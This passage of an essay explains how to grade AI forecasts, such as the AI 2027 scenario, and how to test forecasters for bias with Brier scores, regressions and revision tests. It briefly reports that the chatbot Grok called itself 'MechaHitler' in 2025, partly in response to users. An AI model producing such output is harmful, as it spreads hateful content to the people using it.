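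Some forecasts use vague terms. The scenario predicted that coding and research agents would be "beginning to transform their professions" by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this fairly accurate, citing the fast-growing revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, but revenue doesn't show whether a profession has changed. The scenario also predicted that companies would "frequently" update their models by late 2025, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the word had never been defined. For such terms, the compiler can write a strict rule and a lenient one before looking up the outcome. If the two rules lead to different results, the forecast is ambiguous and should count as neither a hit nor a miss.

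A precise rule can still test the wrong claim. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. The AI Forecast Ledger scores this forecast on whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and counts it as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That rise is good evidence against Hinton's advice about training, but it doesn't establish whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists do.

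A forecast with no deadline can come true but can never fail, so it should be listed as unresolved unless the issuer agrees to a date. An approximate deadline needs an exact date, and a forecast of a test score needs an exact source for the result. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the best actual score at 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress surprisingly slow. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, put the same model's score at 80% in August and called the forecast remarkably close. The two assessments probably used results from different test settings. Measured from a starting score of 72%, reaching 74.5% achieves 19% of the predicted gain, and reaching 80% achieves 62%.

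*"Could" statements.* For a statement that no outcome can refute, such as Coxon's "things could be out of control already", the compiler should ask the issuer for a probability and, if none comes, leave the statement unscored. Inventing a number would test the compiler's reading of the issuer. But "could" sometimes describes an ability, which people can test. In *AI 2027* the leading company's model "could offer substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons" by late 2025. A similar warning about the future might become this question:

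> By 31 December 2027, will a government institute or peer-reviewed journal publish a randomised trial in which novices using a publicly released AI model complete at least twice as many steps of a specified harmless laboratory procedure as novices using only a search engine? If nobody publishes a trial of this design, the question is void.

The new question covers only part of the warning. It replaces a weapon with a harmless procedure, terrorists who may have training with novices, and design with laboratory work. It also excludes unreleased models, although the one in the scenario was internal. The factor of two is arbitrary, and a smaller advantage might still be dangerous. A "no" would therefore not rule out much of the original warning, and a "yes" would not show that anyone could finish a weapon. The record should keep both wordings so that readers can see the difference.

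The scenario *AI 2027* was presented as "one of many possible futures", but its stated goal was predictive accuracy. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is only 11%. A compiler should therefore split a scenario into separate claims and not call the whole scenario false because one detail fails. But presenting a scenario as one possibility doesn't excuse every miss, because if it was a best guess, its details should turn out closer to events than those of rival scenarios.

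*Later clarifications.* In November 2025, the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work), but that their medians were somewhat later. If so, they thought events would more likely than not move more slowly than in the scenario. A note added seven months after publication is weak evidence of what they believed at the time, but this one fits the subtitle Astral Codex Ten had used to introduce the scenario, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The compiler should record a clarification as a separate, dated entry, look for earlier evidence for it, and still score the original wording.

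The compiler should keep a forecast in the record after its issuer deletes it, and note the deletion. Leaving out deleted posts would reward issuers who remove their mistakes. A deletion isn't proof of bias, since people delete posts for many reasons. If a forecast survives only in someone else's quotation, the compiler should mark it as second-hand.

### How the authors graded AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grading in February 2026. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated a *pace of progress*, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They put the overall pace at roughly 65%, so the nine months from April to December 2025 brought about six months of the scenario's progress. The figure does not mean that 65% of the predictions came true.

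That estimate came from averaging within categories, such as computing power and revenue, and then across them, which gave results between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference is largely due to computing power, which accounted for 7 of the 15 predictions and was mostly on pace. For example, if those seven had all scored 100% and the other eight, spread over four categories, had all scored 50%, the individual predictions would average 73% but the five categories would average 60%.

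The AI Futures Project preferred the categories because its staff are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That reason is sensible, and the method gave them a lower score than the alternative, so it is hard to argue that they chose it to flatter themselves. Still, someone else could reasonably have used the alternative and reported 84%. Fixing the weights when the scenario was published would have prevented this choice from affecting the result.

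The results for coding tasks depend on what counts as the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. It grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, chosen from the runs in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. That figure includes an adjustment for METR's later changes to its tests. But the horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the authors originally published, which contained an error. They say a forecast from their newer model would have produced a figure between the two.

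A test of what the issuer told the public should use 0.66, because readers saw the graph. The 1.04 figure is useful for judging the model behind the graph. The graph was more alarming than the model, but this would be reporting bias only if the authors had known about the error and repeated such errors systematically.

The lowest grade went to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic took the graders' figure of 17% to mean that uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that they had since lowered their estimate of starting uplift, so the trend had roughly the expected slope but began lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had expected uplift to go from 1.30 to 1.60, and now think it went from 1.05 to 1.35. The rise is as large as predicted, but measured from the original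 starting point of 1.30, uplift has risen by only 0.05, or 17% of the expected 0.30. In the same discussion, Lifland described the pace as 17% *slower* than predicted, which would make it 83% of the predicted pace. Publishing the formula beside each grade would prevent this confusion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but did not give a count. Some of their verdicts were lenient. They accepted the "spirit" of a prediction that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs, although they doubted that people used them this way very often. They were stricter about the race between companies, where the scenario put the leader three to nine months ahead and they now estimated zero to two months. They left undecided the prediction that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked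 them. In 2025 the chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed.

A note added to the grading in July 2026 raised the overall pace to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of new data. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method. Part of the change came from faster progress, such as growth in AI companies' revenue, but the set of questions had changed too. The update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions, split uplift into public and internal estimates, and left out a prediction about Chinese computing power for lack of data. Removing the benchmark predictions probably raised the average, while removing the computing predictions may have lowered it. Keeping the February questions and their grades,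 and reporting the new ones separately, would show how much progress had sped up.

The authors' largest error in August was about how important the public considers AI. Their chosen survey showed no progress, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. Perhaps they should have, but the old measure must stay in the record, or forecasters could replace every measure on which they did badly.

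News coverage can omit these details. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported to business readers that "progress toward AGI" had reached about two-thirds of the expected pace. The graders had measured a mix of benchmarks, revenue, valuations, computing power and uplift, and nobody knows how far any of these is from AGI. The scenario's individual predictions also had no probabilities attached, so the grading can't produce a Brier score or show whether the authors were well calibrated.

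### Who grades, and what a partial hit is worth

Grading one's own forecasts is better than never checking them, and forecasters often know best what they meant, but they also have a reputation to protect. In this case, the forecasters use the measured pace to adjust their later forecasts, so a favourable grade supports their present views as well as their past ones. Self-graders can also be too harsh. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), one forecaster recounts deciding that his prediction about AI and top mathematics journals had clearly failed, then finding the case more ambiguous.

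The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, also grades its own forecasts. It makes roughly ten predictions each year, never edits them, and publishes a verdict with a reason a year later. Of 69 graded forecasts, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. A partial was "directionally right" but failed a specific condition, such as the size of the event or the company involved. The report publishes a strict hit rate and a second figure that gives partials half credit. The table adds a third figure that gives them full credit.

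| Forecasts | Partials count as misses | Partials count as half | Partials count as hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2025 (10) | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All, 2018 to 2025 (69) | 48% | 57% | 67% |

For the 2025 forecasts, half of which were partials, the choice of scoring rule matters most. The State of AI Report tells readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". One partial was a prediction that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and affect some of the 2026 elections. The report gives credit for the opposition becoming a campaign issue, but not for an effect on results. Separate questions about the campaign and the results would have made half credit unnecessary.

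A full hit can also be less impressive than it sounds. The State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake its American rivals on "a major leaderboard". It scored this as a hit, as the wording allowed, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a web development leaderboard, but noted that this wasn't overall supremacy.

The AI Forecast Ledger has no partial verdicts. It labels some open forecasts "on track" but doesn't count them until they settle, which is sensible because a forecast that is on track can still fail. It publishes its grading rules, archived evidence and a history of changes, and has two AI models check its verdicts. These practices make its grades easier to dispute, but they don't correct for its selection of high-profile forecasts.

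### When a company declares the outcome

Even a careful outside grader may depend on evidence from an organisation that benefits from the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that the bioweapons prediction seemed on track because OpenAI had raised its biological risk level to "High" and Anthropic had moved to ASL-3, the third level of its safety scale. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and that OpenAI had said it expected *upcoming* models to reach "High". Both statements were precautionary, and warnings issued at a low threshold are weak evidence that the danger already exists.

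The company may declare a level early to look responsible, or late because the level requires expensive safeguards. It can also redefine the level. A forecaster who works there may influence the decision that settles the forecast.

Measurements from inside a company raise the same problem. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026 about how much AI sped up their coding, the average answer was a factor of four. A METR study published in February had found a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, METR believes its own figure is too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, while Lifland and colleagues think Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the effect. Although the two sources measured different people at different times, a forecast that coding uplift would reach two by spring 2026 could be scored as correct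 using Anthropic's survey or wrong using METR's study, so the resolution rule has to specify the source beforehand.

When a forecast concerns a company's risk level, the compiler can write two questions: whether the company will declare the level by a certain date, and whether a named outside body will find the underlying ability in a specified test by the same date. The first is easy to resolve but concerns the company's conduct. If a company regularly declares a level long before outsiders find the ability, over several models, it either has a low alarm threshold or leans towards alarm. A company that regularly declares it afterwards, despite having had the model first, may lean towards reassurance.

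## Scoring the record and testing it for bias

The scorer should first code every question so that 1 is the more alarming outcome. If an issuer gives an 80% chance that a model will pass a safety test, the scorer records a 20% chance that it will fail. Otherwise an issuer that exaggerates danger would have positive errors on some questions and negative errors on others, and averaging them could hide the exaggeration. A question with no clearly more alarming answer can still count towards the Brier score, which is the same under either coding, but not towards a test of whether the issuer overstates or understates danger.

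Suppose an issuer states 30% on 40 independent questions and 8 of the events happen. Its mean signed error is 30% − 20%, or +10 percentage points, so its forecasts overstated the risk on average. Its Brier score is (8 × 0.49 + 32 × 0.09)/40 = 0.17. Forecasting 20% every time would have given a slightly better score of 0.16, but nobody knew beforehand that a fifth of the events would happen. A fairer baseline is a number that was available when the issuer made its forecasts, such as the frequency of similar events in earlier years.

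### What the Brier score combines

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. The scorer puts forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ forecasts of *p*ₖ, a share *ō*ₖ of its events happened, and *ō* is the share across all *N* questions, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

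The calibration term is zero when each group's events happen as often as the issuer said. The resolution term, which is unrelated to resolving a question, measures how well the issuer separated likely events from unlikely ones. The uncertainty term depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen.

The table compares the issuer above with two others who answer the same 40 questions. Both of the others rate the same 10 questions as riskier than the rest. The forecast event happens in 5 of those 10 questions and in 3 of the other 30.

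| Stated probabilities | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on all 40 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 | +10 points |
| 50% on 10, 10% on 30 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 60% on 10, 20% on 30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +10 points |

The issuer in the last row overstates the danger by as much as the one in the first, but it scores better than a constant forecast of 20% because it can tell the questions apart. A bad Brier score can come from ignorance rather than bias.

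Luck also inflates the calibration term. A perfectly calibrated issuer who said 30% on 40 questions would have a calibration term of about 0.005 on average, half the first issuer's. Splitting the same questions into more groups inflates the term further, because each group's frequency is based on fewer questions.

### Testing the average error

The simplest test for bias asks whether the mean signed error is larger than luck would explain. If every forecast is calibrated and the questions are independent, then

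$$z = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - o_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

is roughly normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the example the issuer predicted 12 events and 8 happened, so *z* = 4/√8.4, or about 1.4. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires more than 1.64. Counting exactly, an honest issuer whose 30% forecasts were right would see 8 or fewer events about 11% of the time. Six or fewer would have been enough to reject calibration.

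A one-sided test is fair only if the scorer predicted the direction of the error before looking at the record, for example from an incentive profile. Otherwise the test should be two-sided, with a threshold of 1.96. Anyone who tests 20 honest issuers at the 5% level should expect to wrongly flag one as biased, on average.

This test can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose an issuer gives forecasts of 90% and 10% equally often, and the events happen 70% and 30% of the time, respectively. Its average error is zero, although it overstates the first set of risks by 20 percentage points and understates the second by the same amount. The test can also give a significant result when there is no bias, if the scorer treats conditional forecasts as unconditional.

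### Fitting a line to the outcomes

The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, which feedback from warnings can upset, catches some of the errors that cancel. The scorer fits the line

$$o_i = a + b\,p_i + \text{error}$$

and tests whether *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 together. For the issuer who says 90% and 10%, the slope *b* is 0.5 and the intercept *a* is 0.25, which shows that its forecasts are too extreme. For the issuer who says 60% and 20%, the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.10, the pattern of someone who adds ten points to everything. The Weather Channel turned a 5% chance of rain into 20% but left 70% alone, which would give a slope of 1.3 and an intercept of −0.21.

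The regression can't test the issuer who always says 30%, because estimating a slope requires forecasts that vary. It also assumes that the questions are independent and that a straight line describes the error reasonably well. Outcomes vary more when forecasts are near 50% than when they are near 0% or 100%, so the scorer should use standard errors that allow for this.

With only 40 questions, the standard error of the slope for the 60%-and-20% issuer is about 0.4, so the true slope could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8. The joint test is also less likely than the average-error test to detect a constant exaggeration, because it checks for several kinds of error at once. About 32% of the time, calibrated forecasts would depart from the ideal line by at least as much as this issuer's did.

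### Asking what would make the forecasts rational

Both tests assume that the forecaster dislikes overestimates and underestimates equally. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) point out in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* that this is often false. A shop loses customers if it underestimates demand and pays for storage if it overestimates it, and these losses may be unequal. An organisation may likewise fear missing a disaster more than raising a false alarm.

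They reverse the usual procedure. Instead of assuming equal costs and testing whether the forecasts are rational, they ask which costs would make the forecasts rational. In one version, the forecaster's penalty for an error is

$$\begin{cases}\alpha\,(o-p)^2 & \text{if the forecast was too low}\\(1-\alpha)\,(o-p)^2 & \text{if the forecast was too high}\end{cases}$$

When *α* is one-half, this is the ordinary squared error. A higher *α* means that the forecaster minds understating the risk more. The estimate of *α* is the total of the errors on the high side divided by the total of all errors, ignoring signs. In the example, 32 forecasts were too high by 0.3 and 8 were too low by 0.7, so

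$$\hat\alpha = \frac{32 \times 0.3}{32 \times 0.3 + 8 \times 0.7} = 0.63$$

The issuer's forecasts would be rational for someone who considers forecasting too low 1.7 times as bad as forecasting too high by the same amount (0.63/0.37). With only 40 questions, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.7, a range that includes 1, where both errors are equally bad.

Some value of *α* will always explain the average error, so this calculation alone can't show that forecasts are irrational. The test requires other information that the issuer had at the time. Suppose 20 of the questions concerned cyberattacks and 20 concerned biology, and 7 of the 8 events were cyberattacks. The ratio that fits the forecasts is 0.8 for cyberattacks and 8.1 for biology. If forecast errors had the same consequences for the issuer in both subjects, no single ratio would explain the record, and the issuer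 probably failed to use what it knew about the difference between the subjects. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Elliott and colleagues designed the method for continuous quantities and applied it to IMF and OECD forecasts of the G7 countries' budget deficits. Allowing for forecasters who treat errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other could change the conclusion about whether those forecasts were rational. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) later concluded, in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, that the standard tests are poor at distinguishing such forecasters from irrational ones.

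Patton and Timmermann show that a scorer can test forecasts without knowing how bad each kind of error is for the forecaster, but only by assuming more about how the events arise. The scorer must also choose which facts the forecaster should have used, and could keep trying different facts until the forecasts fail. Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, offer a statistical procedure for choosing among many candidate facts. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu add that anyone who estimates how bad errors are for a forecaster should state whether the forecasts could have changed the outcome.

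A high *α* does not justify publishing a probability higher than the issuer believes. An issuer that believes the risk is 20% but publishes 30% because it fears missing a disaster has a reporting bias, even if it means well. It should publish 20% and warn at a lower threshold. A high *α* also does not reveal the motive, because an issuer may raise its number to attract donations or because it sincerely fears a disaster.

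A long record of low-probability forecasts might help distinguish the effect of weighting errors unequally from that of the side reward modelled earlier. Weighting errors 1.7 to 1 turns a 20% forecast into 30%, but a 5% forecast into only about 8%. The side reward adds the same number of percentage points to every forecast, so if it turns 20% into 30%, it turns 5% into 15%.

### Issuers with opposite stakes

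Another approach is to compare two issuers that answered the same questions but stood to gain from opposite answers. Suppose a developer with reasons to sound reassuring gives a probability of 15% on each of the same 40 questions. Its mean signed error is −5 points and its Brier score is 0.1625. The two issuers' forecasts differ by 15 points on every question. That gap is far too consistent to be an accident, but it doesn't show which issuer is biased.

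Only the outcomes can help with that. The Diebold-Mariano test, which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, set out, compares the two issuers' average scores:

$$t = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\bar S_A - \bar S_B}{\hat\sigma}$$

Here *S̄* is each issuer's average Brier score and *σ̂* is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences in score. If the questions are independent and both issuers have the same expected score, *t* is roughly normal. In the example the average difference is 0.0075 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so *t* is about 0.4. The developer has the better score, but the record gives almost no reason to prefer it.

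The comparison assumes that the issuers differ mainly in what they stand to gain. But they may also know different things, for example when a developer has already seen its next model, and people who join a campaign group may have been more worried before they joined. Comparing two issuers also won't reveal a mistake they share.

Following one person through a change of employer removes some of these differences. The scorer compares the change in that person's forecasts with the change in similar people's forecasts over the same period:

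$$(\text{mover after} - \text{mover before}) - (\text{stayer after} - \text{stayer before})$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's history allows a rough test of whether joining OpenAI changed his forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which he and his colleague Eli Lifland thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Kokotajlo's date moved from 2029 in early 2022 to 2027 by December of that year, after he had joined OpenAI. But Lifland, who did not join OpenAI, moved his date by more, from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024. The comparison is limited because the two men started from very different dates and the periods only partly overlap.

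The history gives both early 2022 and late 2022 as the date Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, so it is hard to tell which of his forecasts came before he worked there. His departure is a little more informative. His median forecast for AGI was 2027 in February 2024, shortly before he resigned, and still 2027 in January 2025. The lack of a large jump after he left is evidence that his employer had not influenced what he said, but it is weak evidence, partly because an early date for AGI can please investors as well as alarm the public.

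A person's colleagues may influence their forecasts as much as their employer does. In 2021, Lifland discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field selected for people with short timelines. He now attributes the change in his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. They may have persuaded him with good arguments, or he may have drifted towards his friends' views. A test based on employers alone would miss this influence.

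### When changes of mind are predictable

Scorers can also test an issuer's forecast revisions for bias, often before anyone knows the outcomes. An honest forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who says 30% today but expects to say 20% next month should say 20% now. An issuer that inflates its early forecasts and then lowers them as the deadline approaches will revise downward on average.

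Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a further test from the same principle. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and *uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*). For an honest forecaster with a sound understanding of the evidence, the two are linked:

$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

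Expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Their example is someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, and the total movement is 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

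If the issuer never revises a forecast, the only movement is from the stated probability to 0 or 1, so the movement equals the Brier penalty. The issuer who says 30% on 40 questions starts with a total uncertainty of 40 × 0.21 = 8.4 and has a total movement of 40 × 0.17 = 6.8. Its Brier score is better than it would be on average if 30% were the right probability, because fewer events happened than it predicted.

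Now suppose the issuer had wavered before the deadline, going from 30% to 50% and back on half the questions and from 30% to 10% and back on the other half. This would add 0.08 to the movement on each question and raise the total to 10.0, or 19% more than the uncertainty it resolved. To check whether luck could explain such an excess, Augenblick and Rabin calculate movement minus uncertainty reduction for every step, and divide the average by its standard error:

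$$Z = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(\bar m - \bar r)}{s}$$

Here *n* is the number of steps, *m̄* the average movement, *r̄* the average reduction in uncertainty, and *s* the standard deviation of the difference. In the example *Z* is about 1.2, so luck could explain the excess. But a plot of this issuer's revisions would show that each one reversed the last. The movement test mainly detects a tendency to drift back towards 50% or away from it, and other tests are better for other patterns.

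People with no stake in raising alarm commonly fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 forecasters of nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found about 20% more movement than resolved uncertainty. Forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on incentives. In an experiment and in betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. An issuer that revises its forecast after every minor AI story might also be overreacting to weak evidence.

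An honest forecaster of rare disasters can also fail the test. Someone forecasting a disaster by the end of 2027 might lower the probability slightly every week that nothing happens. The revisions would nearly always be downward, and correctly so, because a rare jump to 100% balances the many small falls. Anyone who looked only at the quiet weeks would see a predictable decline and suspect that the forecaster had exaggerated the risk. Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend using their *Z* statistic only when the total movement is at least 3. A ten-point revision contributes 0.01, so it would take 300 of them to reach 3.

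### AI Futures' changing dates

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full history of its forecast revisions. The table gives its authors' median dates for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
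| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both lengthened their timelines during 2025, although Lifland first shortened his by a year. He attributed the lengthening partly to corrections to the group's forecasting model. Both then shortened their timelines in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One reason was that new measurements from METR suggested the length of coding task AI can complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also thought AI would need to handle three-year tasks before it could replace a company's programmers, and he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Outsiders can check the doubling time against METR's data, but the one-year threshold rests on Kokotajlo's judgement.

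The revision test is unreliable for median dates, which, unlike probabilities, can move predictably even when the forecaster is honest. Suppose someone always gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the next year if it hasn't arrived already. Their median date is then always about three years away, so it moves a year later every year until AGI arrives. Kokotajlo moved his median date later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, four in a row would share a direction one time in eight, but an honest forecaster's median doesn't have to meet that condition.

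By contrast, the probability of AGI by a fixed date should not change on average. On the same assumption, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 67% at the start of 2026. A year later it will be 59% if AGI hasn't arrived and 100% if it has, and these average 67% when weighted by their probabilities. Using average dates doesn't solve the problem either. Augenblick and Rabin proved that, without some knowledge of how uncertain a forecaster is, any sequence of expected values could come from rational updating, however much it swings.

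Kokotajlo's history does include two probabilities for the same date. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The movement was 0.01, while uncertainty rose from 0.21 to 0.24. A single revision of this size can't show whether his forecasts are biased.

The direction of the revisions is still some evidence about bias. The group announced later dates in 2025, after its scenario had become famous, and moved them earlier again in 2026. A constant reward for alarm would not explain the first change, and a wish to avoid an embarrassing miss as the date approached would not explain the second. Responding to evidence fits both changes well, although people who respond to evidence may still give too much weight to the latest news.

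Forecasts can also appear to have been revised when only the reported statistic or the assumptions have changed. Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that the group had delayed its prediction from 2027, but they were comparing its old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had been 2028, so the newspapers overstated his delay by a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported slightly shorter timelines in August 2026, but it also made all the group's forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who had previously allowed for a government slowdown would give an earlier date because of this change alone.

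In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project accepted the main principle of the revision test. It wrote that its uncertainty should fall on average as evidence arrives "or else we're messing something up", but could rise if progress slowed. Outsiders could check this if the project gave probabilities for the same dates in every update. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, has already given a 60% chance that by January 2030 a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and an 80% chance by January 2035.

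### Why disasters alone make a bad test

After a disaster, people want to know who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues show why judging forecasters this way favours those who always predict disaster, a problem they call the *forecaster's dilemma*.

In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a perfect forecaster knows everything that anyone could know about a quantity in advance. An "extremist" knows the same but always adds 2.5 to the forecast, which is a large exaggeration because the quantity has a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. When only the highest 5% of outcomes were scored, the perfect forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61. The extremist did better on these cases because the highest outcomes usually exceed even the best forecast, so an exaggerated forecast comes closer. The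 effect is strongest when events are hard to predict, and disappears when forecasters have very good information.

The same thing happens with the 40 questions if only the 8 events that happened are scored. On those 8, the issuer who said 30% has a Brier score of 0.49, a calibrated issuer who said 20% has 0.64, and an issuer who always said 100% has a perfect 0. On all 40 questions, the issuer who always said 100% scores 0.80. Selecting by outcome makes the calibrated issuer appear to have understated the danger by 80 percentage points.

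This matters even if people only remember disasters better than quiet years. Suppose they score every forecast of a disaster that happened but only a tenth of the forecasts of disasters that didn't. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that such outcome-dependent weights stop a proper scoring rule from being proper. An issuer who believes 5% would get the best expected score by saying

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = 34\%$$

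*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that nobody evaluates an exaggerated forecast until an extreme event happens, so the forecaster risks nothing in the meantime. But the penalty for failing to warn can be severe. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015, but other experts could reasonably have concluded that it was safer to warn.

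Critics make the opposite mistake when they collect only warnings that did not come true. A forecaster who always said 0% would get a perfect score on the 32 questions where nothing happened.

The remedy is to score every question and to group forecasts by the probability the issuer gave, never by the outcome. Scorers can check how often events occurred when an issuer said 70% or more, because the issuer chose that number before knowing the outcome. They can also give questions about disasters extra weight, provided they fix the weights beforehand and apply them whatever the outcome. Extra weighting may not help them tell good forecasters from bad. In one set of simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests that used an unweighted score performed at least as well as tests that concentrated on extremes.

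### How many questions a test needs

*Power* is the chance that a test will detect a bias that exists. In the main example, suppose the true rate is 20% and the issuer keeps forecasting 30%. With 40 questions, the test of average error would detect this bias only about 29% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that an issuer is unbiased.

For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the number of independent questions required to tell a stated probability *p* from a true rate *q* is approximately

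$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p(1-p)} + 0.842\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{p-q}\right)^2$$

| Stated probability | True rate | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 36 |
| 30% | 20% | 119 |
| 10% | 5% | 183 |
| 5% | 10% | 149 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1,990 |

A scorer would need an issuer's answers to about 183 questions to have a good chance of noticing that it reports every 5% risk as 10%. If the issuer reported every 0.5% risk as 1%, the scorer would need nearly 2,000. The most serious AI warnings concern rare events, and no organisation is likely to make thousands of resolvable forecasts about them.

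The true numbers are higher still, because many questions about AI share a cause. If a new training method speeds up progress, test scores, revenue, cyberattacks and job losses may all exceed expectations together. A single shortage of chips, for example, could have made most of the computing-power predictions in *AI 2027* wrong. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth only

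$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 183 questions are worth about 18. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 20. In the main example, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 40 questions to about 8 and the test statistic from 1.4 to 0.6.

Repeated forecasts overlap in a similar way. If an issuer forecasts the next twelve months every month, consecutive forecasts have eleven months in common, and one surprise can cause errors in every forecast that covers it. The Diebold-Mariano test can allow for this by including the correlations between nearby errors when it estimates *σ̂*. Including them usually increases the estimated uncertainty, so a scorer who leaves them out will too often find biases that aren't there.

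A scorer can get more independent evidence by choosing questions from different subjects and periods. If questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.05 inside each group and none between groups, each group provides about as much information as seven independent questions. Detecting the difference between 10% and 5% would then take 27 groups.

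## What the resolved AI forecasts show

Several groups of forecasters have made predictions about AI that people can now check against events. None has answered the hundreds of independent questions needed to detect a small bias, but some of their errors were large enough to be informative anyway.

### The 2022 tournament

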